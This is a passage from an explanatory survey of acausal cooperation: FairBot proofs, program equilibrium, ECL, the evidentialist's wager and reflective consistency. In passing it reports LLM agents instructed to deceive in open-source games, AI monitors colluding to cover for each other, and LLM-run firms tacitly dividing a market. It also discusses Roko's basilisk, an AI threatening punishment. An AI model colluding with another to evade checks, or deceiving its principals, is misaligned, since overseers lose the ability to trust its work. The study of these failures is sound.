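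When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate, but this is much less obvious. Each copy seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so it looks as though both searches will fail and both copies will defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, reports seeing dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without a hint. All of them got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

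Vladimir Slepnev first showed that the two copies of FairBot cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, as the five-and-ten problem did. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. FairBot searches all proofs, so it would find this one and cooperate. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
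2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code alone, so the proof system can prove it too.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

One finite proof covers both copies because it refers to its own provability, so neither has to work through an endless chain of predictions.

The argument also works for programs that aren't copies of each other. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so B is true if A is provable, and A is true if B is provable. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is then provable, so both programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, highlights that the programs do this without checking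 whether they are copies. They can use different programming languages and, within limits, different proof systems.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides the demonstration into a proof that the FairBots cooperate with each other and an argument that neither player gains by switching to a different program, since FairBot will not cooperate with a program that defects against it.

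Mutual defection would also have been consistent with FairBot's rule. Two FairBots cooperate because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects only if it finds none. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares FairBot with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

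Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the trusting program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled this for a specific proof system by showing that exchanging the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns each program into the other, so they must play opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates.

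A weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, the case above where b is 1. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

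The second proof needs a stronger proof system than the first. To show that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search will fail. That means ruling out a proof of a false statement, which ordinary arithmetic can't do because it can't prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which one program of this general kind is best, but found several obstacles to defining it.

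### Agents with limited time

No real program can search every possible proof, so Critch's version of FairBot considers only proofs shorter than k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. The result covers any two programs with high enough limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

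The limit can change what the program does. In an example from Critch and colleagues, the trusting program plays against one that always defects. If the trusting program can write only ten characters, it can't complete even the simple proof that its opponent defects, so it cooperates and loses. With a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. These programs try strings of characters in alphabetical order, so nobody could run them with such limits. Researchers instead prove theorems about what they would do.

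Proving what an opponent will do is also difficult or impossible if the opponent is something like a large neural network, whose workings are hard to interpret. Simulation avoids this problem if the agents can be kept from simulating each other endlessly. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

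When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without running a further simulation. The program that simulated it copies its move, and so on back up the chain, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. A player who always defected instead would get cooperation from the program only 5% of the time and, with the payoffs used here, would average 0.1, compared with 1 for cooperating.

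The method breaks down with three players because each program simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine in advance how deep the simulations will go. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve every outcome that is possible when programs compare each other's code.

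### Why distant agents can't simply copy these programs

Program equilibrium assumes that each program can read the other's code and that players are committed to running the programs they submit. Under these assumptions, the players' choice is purely causal, because the code a player submits affects what the other program reads and therefore what it does. A causal decision theorist thus has good reason to submit FairBot. Critch points out that the benefit comes from the program being read before it outputs its decision, much as Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent chooses.

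Distant agents may not have each other's code or be committed to their own decisions. They would have to guess the code from general knowledge, and there are vastly more possible programs than anyone could consider. An agent that has decided to build observatories can also change its mind before it uses the metal.

Duclaux and colleagues consider two players who can each always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays whatever move they like. They prove that the only outcomes in which neither player gains by switching to another single program are the ordinary equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect. A partner at the far end of the universe sees nothing of your actual program, so you could replace it with any other without being noticed.

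This result shows that FairBot's success doesn't carry over directly to distant agents, because FairBot's cooperation depends on inspecting the opponent. To cooperate, agents who cannot inspect each other would have to rely entirely on a correlation between their choices, which the theory of program equilibrium doesn't provide. The result doesn't refute acausal trade, however, because the proof holds one player's move fixed while the other switches programs. A causal theorist would also hold it fixed, but a defender of acausal trade would say that when you switch, similar agents probably switch too.

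Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They gave eight simple programs a partial signal about which program they were facing. Each cooperated only if the signal made it probable enough that the opponent was suitable. When the signal reflected how similarly programs behaved and the required probability was 0.8, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed if the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but not if it removed 47%. With the same kind of signal, 14% was enough when the required probability was 0.5, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

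The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on a convention about an unsolved problem in proof length. Still, fairly weak information can be enough for cooperation, which is encouraging. But the signal came from the actual opponent, and an agent that knows only what sorts of mind are common in the universe has no such signal.

### Language models in these games

Until recently, researchers wrote the programs in these games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model answered correctly 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden. Replacing every meaningful name in the code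 with a random string lowered this only to 84%.

Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. After each match, an agent could read its opponent's latest program and revise its own. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximizers always won.

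The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first match, and much less afterwards. The agents had learned to respond to earlier matches, which is ordinary reciprocity. The experiment shows that language models have some of the skills program equilibrium requires, but it is weak evidence about agents who never meet.

Cooperation between AI agents isn't always welcome. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work, and fail if the two cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of such collusion. Based on their results, the remedy would be to restrict what the systems can learn about each other. They caution that much work remains before results about toy programs apply to large neural networks.

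Evidence of collusion without communication also comes from simulated markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ran two firms that sold the same two goods. Without exchanging messages, the firms divided the market, each withdrawing from the good that the other could produce more cheaply. This isn't acausal trade, because the firms interacted repeatedly and each could respond to what the other had done.

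### Too many possible bargains

The third step, settling on terms, looked easy because each civilization could give up only 1. Suppose instead that each can produce up to ten units for the other, and that each unit still lowers its producer's utility by 1 and raises the other's by 5. If both give ten, each gains 50 − 10 = 40. If the first gives three and the second gives ten, the first gains 50 − 3 = 47 and the second gains 15 − 10 = 5. Both still do better than with no deal, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

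The theory of program equilibrium doesn't determine which of these bargains agents will reach. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents, a type of result game theorists call a folk theorem. Agents who can talk would negotiate, but agents who can only predict each other must arrive at the same terms independently. For example, if each will give three units only to a partner who gives ten, neither gives anything.

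Choosing the deal with equal gains requires a common scale for the agents' utilities. Doubling every number in an agent's utility function changes which deal counts as equal, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Armstrong's stipulation about fair deals avoids this problem in his model but doesn't solve it. Ten for ten stands out here only because the example is symmetric.

An agent might try to get better terms by committing to them first. Suppose the first civilization commits to give three units only to a partner who gives ten. If the second predicts this, its best response is to accept, because a gain of five is better than nothing. But the second can make the same commitment in its own favour. This creates a commitment race, and if both commit, there is no trade.

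In a race to commit, "first" refers to the order of reasoning, because distant agents share no clock. An agent that commits before thinking about its partner forces a more thoughtful partner to adapt. This rewards agents for committing before they understand the situation, and it can make skill at prediction a disadvantage. Updatelessness doesn't remove the problem, because a policy chosen before learning anything is itself an early commitment, and two such policies can conflict.

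An agent can remove the reward for greed by accepting unfair terms only some of the time. If the second civilization accepts the three-for-ten demand with probability 0.84, the first expects 0.84 × 47, or about 39.5, which is less than the 40 it would get from equal terms. The trade still goes through most of the time. But this works only if the two have similar ideas of what is fair. If each thinks its own demand is the fair one, each will penalize the other.

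### Threats and Roko's basilisk

If an agent can be influenced by merely predicting a benefit, it might also be influenced by merely predicting a threat. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who posted it in July 2010. Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI that was otherwise benevolent but would punish people who had known it might exist and had not worked to create it. The AI could not affect the past, but the idea was that people who predicted the punishment would help build the AI to avoid being punished. On this account, reading about the threat exposed a person to it.

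Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum, deleted the post and banned discussion of the topic for five years, which mainly made it famous. He rejected the argument but worried that some variant of it might work, and Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea. Later accounts describe the reports of panicked readers as exaggerated. According to one account, Roko had meant the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI.

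The argument fails at several points. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not helped, so a causal agent would not punish them, since that would use resources and gain nothing. An agent that chooses policies might punish people if a policy of doing so had made them more likely to help. But that requires people in the past to have predicted this particular AI's policy well enough that a different policy would have led them to behave differently. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have no such knowledge of a future AI. A vague fear that some AI might punish them would be the same whatever the AI's actual policy was.

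For every AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it, one can also imagine another that punishes people who did. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since a different god might punish the believer. One can still object that the probabilities are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that even a tiny difference matters if the harm is large enough. Any theory that multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes faces this difficulty, and acausal reasoning doesn't make it easier.

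A more general reply is that agents can refuse to reward threats, as an FDT agent does in the blackmail case. A threatener who can predict the refusal gains nothing by making the threat, and might end up worse off by having to carry it out.

Refusal does not protect against every threat, because some agents might threaten people without predicting them well, or might have committed to carrying out their threats before considering whether anyone would give in. Refusing threats also requires a way to tell them from offers. One test is whether the other agent's policy leaves you worse off than if that agent had ignored you. "Build observatories or we will stop planting forests" is a threat if the second civilization would have planted forests for its own reasons, and an offer to trade if it would never have planted any. Agents who have never met may disagree about what it would have done.

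### Norms instead of deals

Critch thinks the usual stories about acausal trade focus too much on pairs of agents, and that stories like the basilisk's focus on the worst of those pairs. In a later essay, Critch argues that one-to-one deals are an inefficient way for distant civilizations to cooperate. A civilization could do better by working out what many others would value and providing that, so that they all have reason to reward the civilization. It could also help determine what conduct this wider society tolerates, for example by refusing certain trades.

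On this view, widely shared norms matter more than particular bargains. Critch's main candidates for such norms concern respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, an alien civilization should get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch compares the search for such norms to moral philosophy, which also looks for arguments that anyone reflecting on how to behave could accept.

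This is also circular, because each agent wants to know whether the others will follow a norm before following it itself. Critch uses Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be "everyone follows the norm", and let T be "if x is provable, x is true". Suppose the agents' rules guarantee x whenever T is provable, and that everyone can prove this about the rules.

1. If x is true, then T is true as well, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
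2. So if x is provable, T is provable too.
3. If T is provable, the agents' rules guarantee x.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if x is provable, x is true. This is T, and the agents have now proved it.
5. By their rules, everyone therefore follows the norm.

The lemma shows that agents can agree to a norm without simulating one another and without any of them going first. Like the FairBot proof, though, it assumes that each agent knows the rules the others follow, and distant agents would have to guess those rules. The lemma also works equally well for bad norms and good ones. Critch argues for boundaries on the grounds that they are basic to living things, which makes the norm plausible but gives no estimate of how many civilizations hold it. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, or expect the norms to prevent human extinction.

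Norms make the early steps of a trade easier. A civilization that follows a very common norm doesn't need to identify a particular partner, estimate the probability that the partner exists, or bargain over terms. But it still needs some reason to think that others are more likely to follow the norm if it does. Otherwise, it could ignore the norm and expect others to treat it no differently.

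## Cooperation with similar agents in a large universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that an agent should compromise with the values of similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe, because they probably decide as it does. An agent can have reason to think that others are more likely to follow a norm if it does, even if all it knows about them is that they reason as it does. ECL depends on this reason alone. Oesterheld (2017) developed the argument at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, calling it "multiverse-wide superrationality".

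### From twenty players to a universe

Oesterheld starts from a game modelled on one of Hofstadter's. Twenty people receive the same letter, which tells them that they all think alike about puzzles of this kind. Each replies with C or D, without talking to the others. Replying C gives every other player $2, and replying D gives the player who chose it $5. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone replies C, but only $5 if everyone replies D. A CDT agent still replies D, because her reply doesn't affect anyone else's.

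An EDT agent may reply C even if the players aren't near copies. Suppose her replying C raises the probability that each other player replies C by d. She then expects an extra 19 × $2 × d and gives up $5, so C is better if d is above about 0.13. The threshold was one half in the two-player dilemma used earlier, and would be 0.00125 in this game with 2,001 players. A slight correlation with enough agents can therefore matter as much as a strong correlation with one.

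Oesterheld doesn't think this argument should much change how people treat each other on Earth, where they usually have better evidence about others than their own choices provide. Suppose a postal worker who has read years of replies, and is nearly always right, tells you that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect. Your own reply then tells you almost nothing more about theirs, so it gives you no evidential reason to cooperate. An updateless agent would cooperate anyway, because players who share a policy of ignoring such news do better. Oesterheld writes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". We can't get such news about agents in parts of the universe we can't observe, so our ignorance about them strengthens the argument for cooperation.

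### The premises

The argument for ECL goes as follows.

1. The universe is very large and contains vast numbers of agents with whom you will never interact.
2. Some of them think about choices like this one much as you do, so if you compromise, they are more likely to compromise too.
3. Some of these similar agents have different values from yours, and they care about what happens in your region, as you care about theirs.
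4. You can find out roughly what they value, and you can promote it where you are.
5. If all of you compromise, each of you does better by your own values than if none of you do.
6. So you have reason to compromise.

The first premise holds if space is infinite or if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality.

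On the second premise, Oesterheld accepts that few distant agents are close copies of anyone here, and that most have probably never considered the question. Suppose 99.99% of them have no correlation with you, but a billion do, and your cooperation raises the chance that each of these cooperates by one percentage point. You can then expect 10 million more agents to cooperate. Agents who never cooperate may benefit from your efforts, but this doesn't reduce what you gain from the rest.

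This calculation multiplies a small number by a huge one, which may seem suspicious. Oesterheld replies that it differs from a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because here a good result is nearly certain. If each ball in a box of a million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue balls. The reply assumes that the correlation is real. If you doubt that your choice is evidence about any of these agents, the same doubt applies to all of them, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it.

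The third premise requires agents who decide as you do but want different things. Oesterheld expects such agents to be common because a decision theory concerns how to pursue any goal. Even pure sadists playing a donation game with payoffs in hours of torture would get more of what they want by cooperating. But the agents must care about distant events. Someone who cares only about his own experiences, or only about keeping certain moral rules himself, gains nothing from what distant agents do.

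We can't promote some values from our region of the universe. Oesterheld imagines aliens called Namuhs, who reason about decisions much as we do but care only about Namuhs, and who couldn't exist under our region's physical laws. To promote other agents' values, we would need at least a rough idea of what they want. We could look to evolution, which probably shaped most of them or their creators, and to research on what people want for societies far from their own. In a set of studies that Oesterheld discusses, people reliably supported a policy if they thought it would make future society more caring and moral, while its effects on competence or economic development mattered much less. This is very weak evidence about aliens, and Oesterheld treats it as tentative.

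The fifth premise fails when goals compete directly for the same resources. If a queen wants only paperclips, a king wants only staples and each has 100 tons of steel, neither gains from a compromise. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare. More often, an agent's own goal becomes hard to advance while other goals remain easy. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering is left, and might be able to add either 1 unit to her own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents who value art, science or friendship. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world full of interesting things and neglected suffering. If both work on whichever goal is easier to advance where they live, both gain.

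### An example with two types of agent

The following example, which is not from Oesterheld's paper, shows how weak the correlation can be. Agents of types A and B have different values. Each agent can either produce 1 unit for its own type's values and nothing for the other's, or compromise and produce 0.8 units for each.

Consider an A-agent who thinks there are n other A-agents and n B-agents. Suppose that her choosing to compromise raises the probability that each of them compromises by d. This has three effects on what she expects for her own values:

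- Her own compromise costs 0.2.
- An expected nd more A-agents compromise, which costs another 0.2 × nd.
- An expected nd more B-agents compromise, which brings 0.8 × nd.

The total is 0.8nd − 0.2(1 + nd), or 0.6nd − 0.2, so compromise is worthwhile when nd is more than one third. If n is a billion, d only has to exceed one in three billion. If d is one in a thousand, she gives up 0.2 units and expects a net gain of about 600,000. A CDT agent would count only the loss of 0.2, because her choice has no causal effect on the others.

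The example assumes that her choice is equally good evidence about both types. This matters because, from her point of view, it is bad news when other A-agents compromise.

### No partner to predict

In the acausal trade between two civilizations described earlier, each had to model the other and predict whether it would reciprocate. An agent who practises ECL does neither and needs only a view about how agents like her tend to decide. The A-agent doesn't have to identify any particular B-agent or ask whether it knows about her.

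Cooperation can benefit you even when the agents you help cannot help you. In one of Oesterheld's games, six players form a circle, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. Nobody can repay the player who gave to them. But if all six think alike, a player who gives can expect the player before her to give too, so she expects $5 rather than the $2 she would get by keeping.

The same reasoning works for a long line of players who don't know their positions. If the players know their positions, the first keeps the money because nobody comes before her. The second foresees this and also keeps it, and so on. Updateless players avoid this because they follow the policy that looked best before they learned their positions.

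Oesterheld applies this to civilizations of unequal power. A civilization that finds a much weaker one could destroy it and take its resources. But if it doesn't know whether a stronger civilization will one day find it, sparing the weaker one is evidence that stronger civilizations would spare it too.

You can safely exclude agents who would never cooperate for such reasons, since no cooperator loses if everyone follows this rule. Oesterheld thinks any stricter rule is risky, because if you look for excuses to exclude other cooperators, they are probably looking for excuses to exclude you. Pretending to cooperate is also pointless, because nobody is watching and you should expect similar agents to pretend too.

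Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, doubts that ECL and acausal trade differ in principle. To know what your compromise is evidence for, you have to work out what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind tries to work out the same thing about you. This looks much like the regress of mutual prediction. Treutlein still sees a practical difference, because humans might manage ECL, while trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, linked the problem to his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

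### Choosing a compromise

The A-agents and B-agents had only one possible compromise. When there are many possible compromises, Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with each agent choosing weights that don't favour its own values. Suppose each of two agents can either take x for itself or give the other slightly more than x. Both are better off if both give, but agents even a little biased toward their own values would miss this gain.

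Choosing the weights is harder. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up can leave some agents with no reason to take part. For example, if a millionaire and a beggar with different goals gave each other equal weight, the millionaire would devote half her resources to the beggar's goals and get little in return. Oesterheld therefore prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, and suggests that rescaling utilities to have equal variance might come close. Treutlein objects that equal-variance rescaling can also leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise, and proposes treating the choice of weights as a bargaining problem.

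In Treutlein's model, n players live in separate regions and cannot interact. Each player has a type, which describes its values and what it is able to do. A player of type t gives probability p(t′ | t) to any other player being of type t′. Treutlein mostly assumes that the value a player gets from different regions simply adds up. (This excludes some values, such as caring about average happiness across the universe.) The expected utility of a player of type t is then:

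what it produces for itself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × what a player of type t′ produces for type t

When n is large, the first part hardly matters, so a compromise benefits a type if it expects to gain more from other types than it expects to lose when players of its own type compromise.

In the example with types A and B, let s be the proportion of agents who are A-agents. If everyone compromises, the A-agents' values gain 0.8 from each B-agent and lose 0.2 from each A-agent. They gain overall only if 0.8 × (1 − s) is more than 0.2 × s, that is, if s is below 0.8. If 90% of agents are A-agents, full compromise leaves the A-agents' values worse off. Both types would still gain if every B-agent compromised and each A-agent did so with probability one third. Many other probabilities would also work, and agents who can't communicate have to settle on one of them.

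The gains also depend on how common each type thinks the other is. Suppose two types have equal resources, and value grows with the square root of the resources used. If each type thinks that half of all players are of the other type, the best symmetric compromise gives it 41% more value than no compromise. The gain falls to about 5% if each thinks the other type makes up a quarter of players, and to about 0.6% at one tenth. Treutlein identifies this with Armstrong's "double decrease". The gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because the returns on each type's own goals then diminish faster.

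Treutlein favours choosing among compromises with the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. In the earlier case of two civilizations that could each produce up to ten units for the other, equal terms gave each a gain of 40, for a product of 1,600. The three-for-ten deal gave gains of 47 and 5, for a product of 235. Doubling one side's utilities would double both products and leave the choice unchanged, so the parties don't need a common scale. The solution also follows from a few plausible axioms. Treutlein suggests it could therefore be a focal point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out.

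Such a compromise is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because that concept treats the players' choices as independent. An agent whose choice is independent of everyone else's does best by pursuing its own values. Treutlein instead uses Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a joint belief about what all the players will do, under which each player's choice maximizes her expected utility conditional on making that choice. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is one example, if each player believes the other will make the same choice.

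Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium without making anyone worse off is a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution if everyone would play an ordinary equilibrium without a deal. The theorem allows many compromises, so an agent can't use it to determine which one to expect. It also takes the players' beliefs about correlation as given, and Treutlein deliberately leaves open where they come from. If the players' choices are independent, only the ordinary equilibria remain.

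Nobody actually bargains in ECL, so it is also unclear what would happen without a deal. Each agent might pursue its own values. In bargaining theory, the parties might instead carry out threats chosen to improve their positions, and the resulting bargain can be worse for some of them than an ordinary equilibrium.

A group of agents may also do better by compromising only among themselves, and Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution sometimes gives a group reason to do so. When values add up across regions, there is always some compromise that no group has reason to leave, provided that a group that leaves expects the others to respond with whichever of their own efficient strategies is worst for it. If the others would instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no such compromise, because a deal between two parties can harm a third.

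### A wager for people who doubt EDT

The arguments above are aimed at people who already accept EDT or a similar theory. But MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that altruists who think CDT is probably correct should still usually act as EDT recommends.

Suppose an altruist faces a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in the boxes. The first box contains a dose that will save one life. The second contains ten such doses if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, foresaw that she would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under causal decision theory (CDT), taking both saves one more life than taking only the second. If she is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, she can weight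 these differences by her confidence. This gives 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of taking only the second box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of taking both, so she takes both.

Suppose that n other agents face similar problems, and that her taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do the same. The figure for CDT doesn't change, because she has no effect on them. The figure for EDT becomes 0.088 × (1 + 0.01 × n), which exceeds 0.99 when n is above 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues consider this threshold easy to meet. They cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives, and some of those people will probably approach such problems as she does.

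The wager assumes that you should hedge, which means giving weight to a theory you think is probably wrong when much more is at stake if it is right. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which one box is certainly empty and the other holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. Taking the empty box as well makes no difference under CDT but is much worse under EDT. Even if you are 90% confident in CDT, you therefore have nothing to lose by leaving the empty box, and it seems clear that you should leave it.

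The main objection is that hedging leads to a regress. If you are uncertain which decision theory is correct, you should presumably also be uncertain how to act under that uncertainty, and so on without end. For example, you might give some credence to the view that you should follow the theory you find most probable, however high the stakes are under the others. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They therefore conclude only that if you should hedge, you should generally act as EDT recommends.

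An infinite universe would contain infinitely many correlated agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider comparing infinite worlds by looking at larger and larger regions around the agent. With this method, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager. But the method conflicts with the plausible principle that if the same people exist in two worlds and each is at least as well off in the first, the first is at least as good. A causal theorist might also conclude that hedging is flawed if it makes nearly everything she does depend on a theory she is almost certain is false.

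Applying the wager to ECL, as Treutlein suggests one might, requires adding the premises about differing values and gains from compromise. In the wager itself, the altruist already values the lives that the other agents save, so she doesn't have to compromise with anyone.

### What adherents would do differently

Because nobody knows in detail what distant agents value, most of Oesterheld's practical advice is general. He recommends putting somewhat more effort into values that many agents are likely to share, such as welfare and justice, and less into local loyalties. He also advises people to be less eager to promote their own values at the expense of other cooperators' values. If you campaign to make your society care more about suffering and less about nature, your campaign is evidence that agents with the opposite priorities are campaigning elsewhere, and the efforts cancel out. Oesterheld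 quotes a similar point by the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested that charities for and against gun control could each donate some of their funding to a cause that both support.

ECL would also give people a reason to encourage cooperation between others. Suppose two groups on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Under ECL, a third party who cares about neither group's goals should still count them equally if both sets of values are equally common among cooperators elsewhere. The totals are 4 if both groups cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she should try to persuade each group to cooperate.

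Oesterheld thinks the most important step may be to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. Such systems would be much better than we are at working out what distant agents want, and they could drop the compromise if they found that no such agents exist. Oesterheld also suggests giving AI systems backup values that are easy for others to compromise with, in case attempts to give them human values fail. Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could worsen other risks from advanced AI.

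Oesterheld describes many of these proposals as tentative ideas to consider further. Some ECL research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), but according to CLR's *Overview* of the subject, ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

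## Whether reflective consistency makes agents act alike

Agents who will never meet might still expect each other to make the same choices if careful thought leads them all to the same decision rule. An agent who had worked out which rule to follow would then know that every other agent who had done so follows the same one.

1. A causal agent that expects a predictor to examine it has reason to turn itself into a one-boxer first.
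2. CDT is therefore not reflectively consistent, because a CDT agent choosing a rule for itself would choose a different one.
3. Under a reflectively consistent rule, an agent cooperates with its copies.
4. Agents that reflect on which rule to follow arrive at such a rule.
5. Agents who know this can expect one another to choose alike, even when they are too far apart for any contact.

Causal theorists can accept the first two steps. The trouble begins with the third.

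### Why a causal agent would change its own rule

Suppose a predictor with 99% accuracy will examine an agent tomorrow and then fill Newcomb's boxes. If the agent is still a two-boxer by then, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If it has rewritten itself to take one box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite. This is ordinary causal reasoning, because the rewrite comes before the prediction and affects it.

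The agent loses this reason if the forecast doesn't depend on the rewrite. For example, a predictor might know what CDT and FDT each recommend but not which one a given agent follows. Changing rules would then not affect what is in the box.

Yudkowsky calls a problem "action-determined" if the outcome depends only on what the agent actually does. No agent does better on these problems than one that follows CDT, so a CDT agent never needs to change for them. Newcomb's problem is only "decision-determined", because the outcome also depends on what the agent is going to do, which the predictor finds out in advance. A causal agent therefore has reason to give up CDT only if it expects someone to predict it and act on the prediction. The mere existence of similar agents beyond its reach, however many there are, does not give it a reason.

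### How much the inconsistency counts against CDT

An agent should sometimes abandon a good decision rule. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, and it reads your mind to check that you aren't weighing the consequences. If you could rewrite yourself to choose alphabetically on that one occasion, you should, but this doesn't make alphabetical order a rational way to choose. Yudkowsky therefore treats reflective inconsistency as a flaw in a rule only in problems where the outcome doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its decision. The usual version of Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but Nozick's original version doesn't, because its predictor penalizes people who decide by tossing a coin.

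Even then, a causal theorist may see no fault. James Joyce imagines a two-boxer called Rachel who admits she would like to be the type of person who gets the million. In his account, she wants the options such people have, but still thinks everyone should take the extra thousand. Yudkowsky replies that the predictor responds only to what people of this type choose, so Rachel is really wishing she chose differently.

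Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offer a more general defence, which Meacham (2010) explains in *Binding and Its Consequences* with one of their cases. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the next one makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

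Eve would avoid this if she could bind herself to stop after some number of pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her problem is her inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Under this principle, CDT's result in Newcomb's problem wouldn't count against it whenever an agent that could bind itself in advance would have become rich. Meacham argues that we should reject the principle.

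Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory self-recommending if, when used to choose a decision theory, it permits choosing itself. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory are not self-recommending, and argues that this counts against them.

EDT has a similar problem. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives you one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla and brings no reward. You then choose an ice cream, and you get an extra $1,000 if you choose vanilla. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

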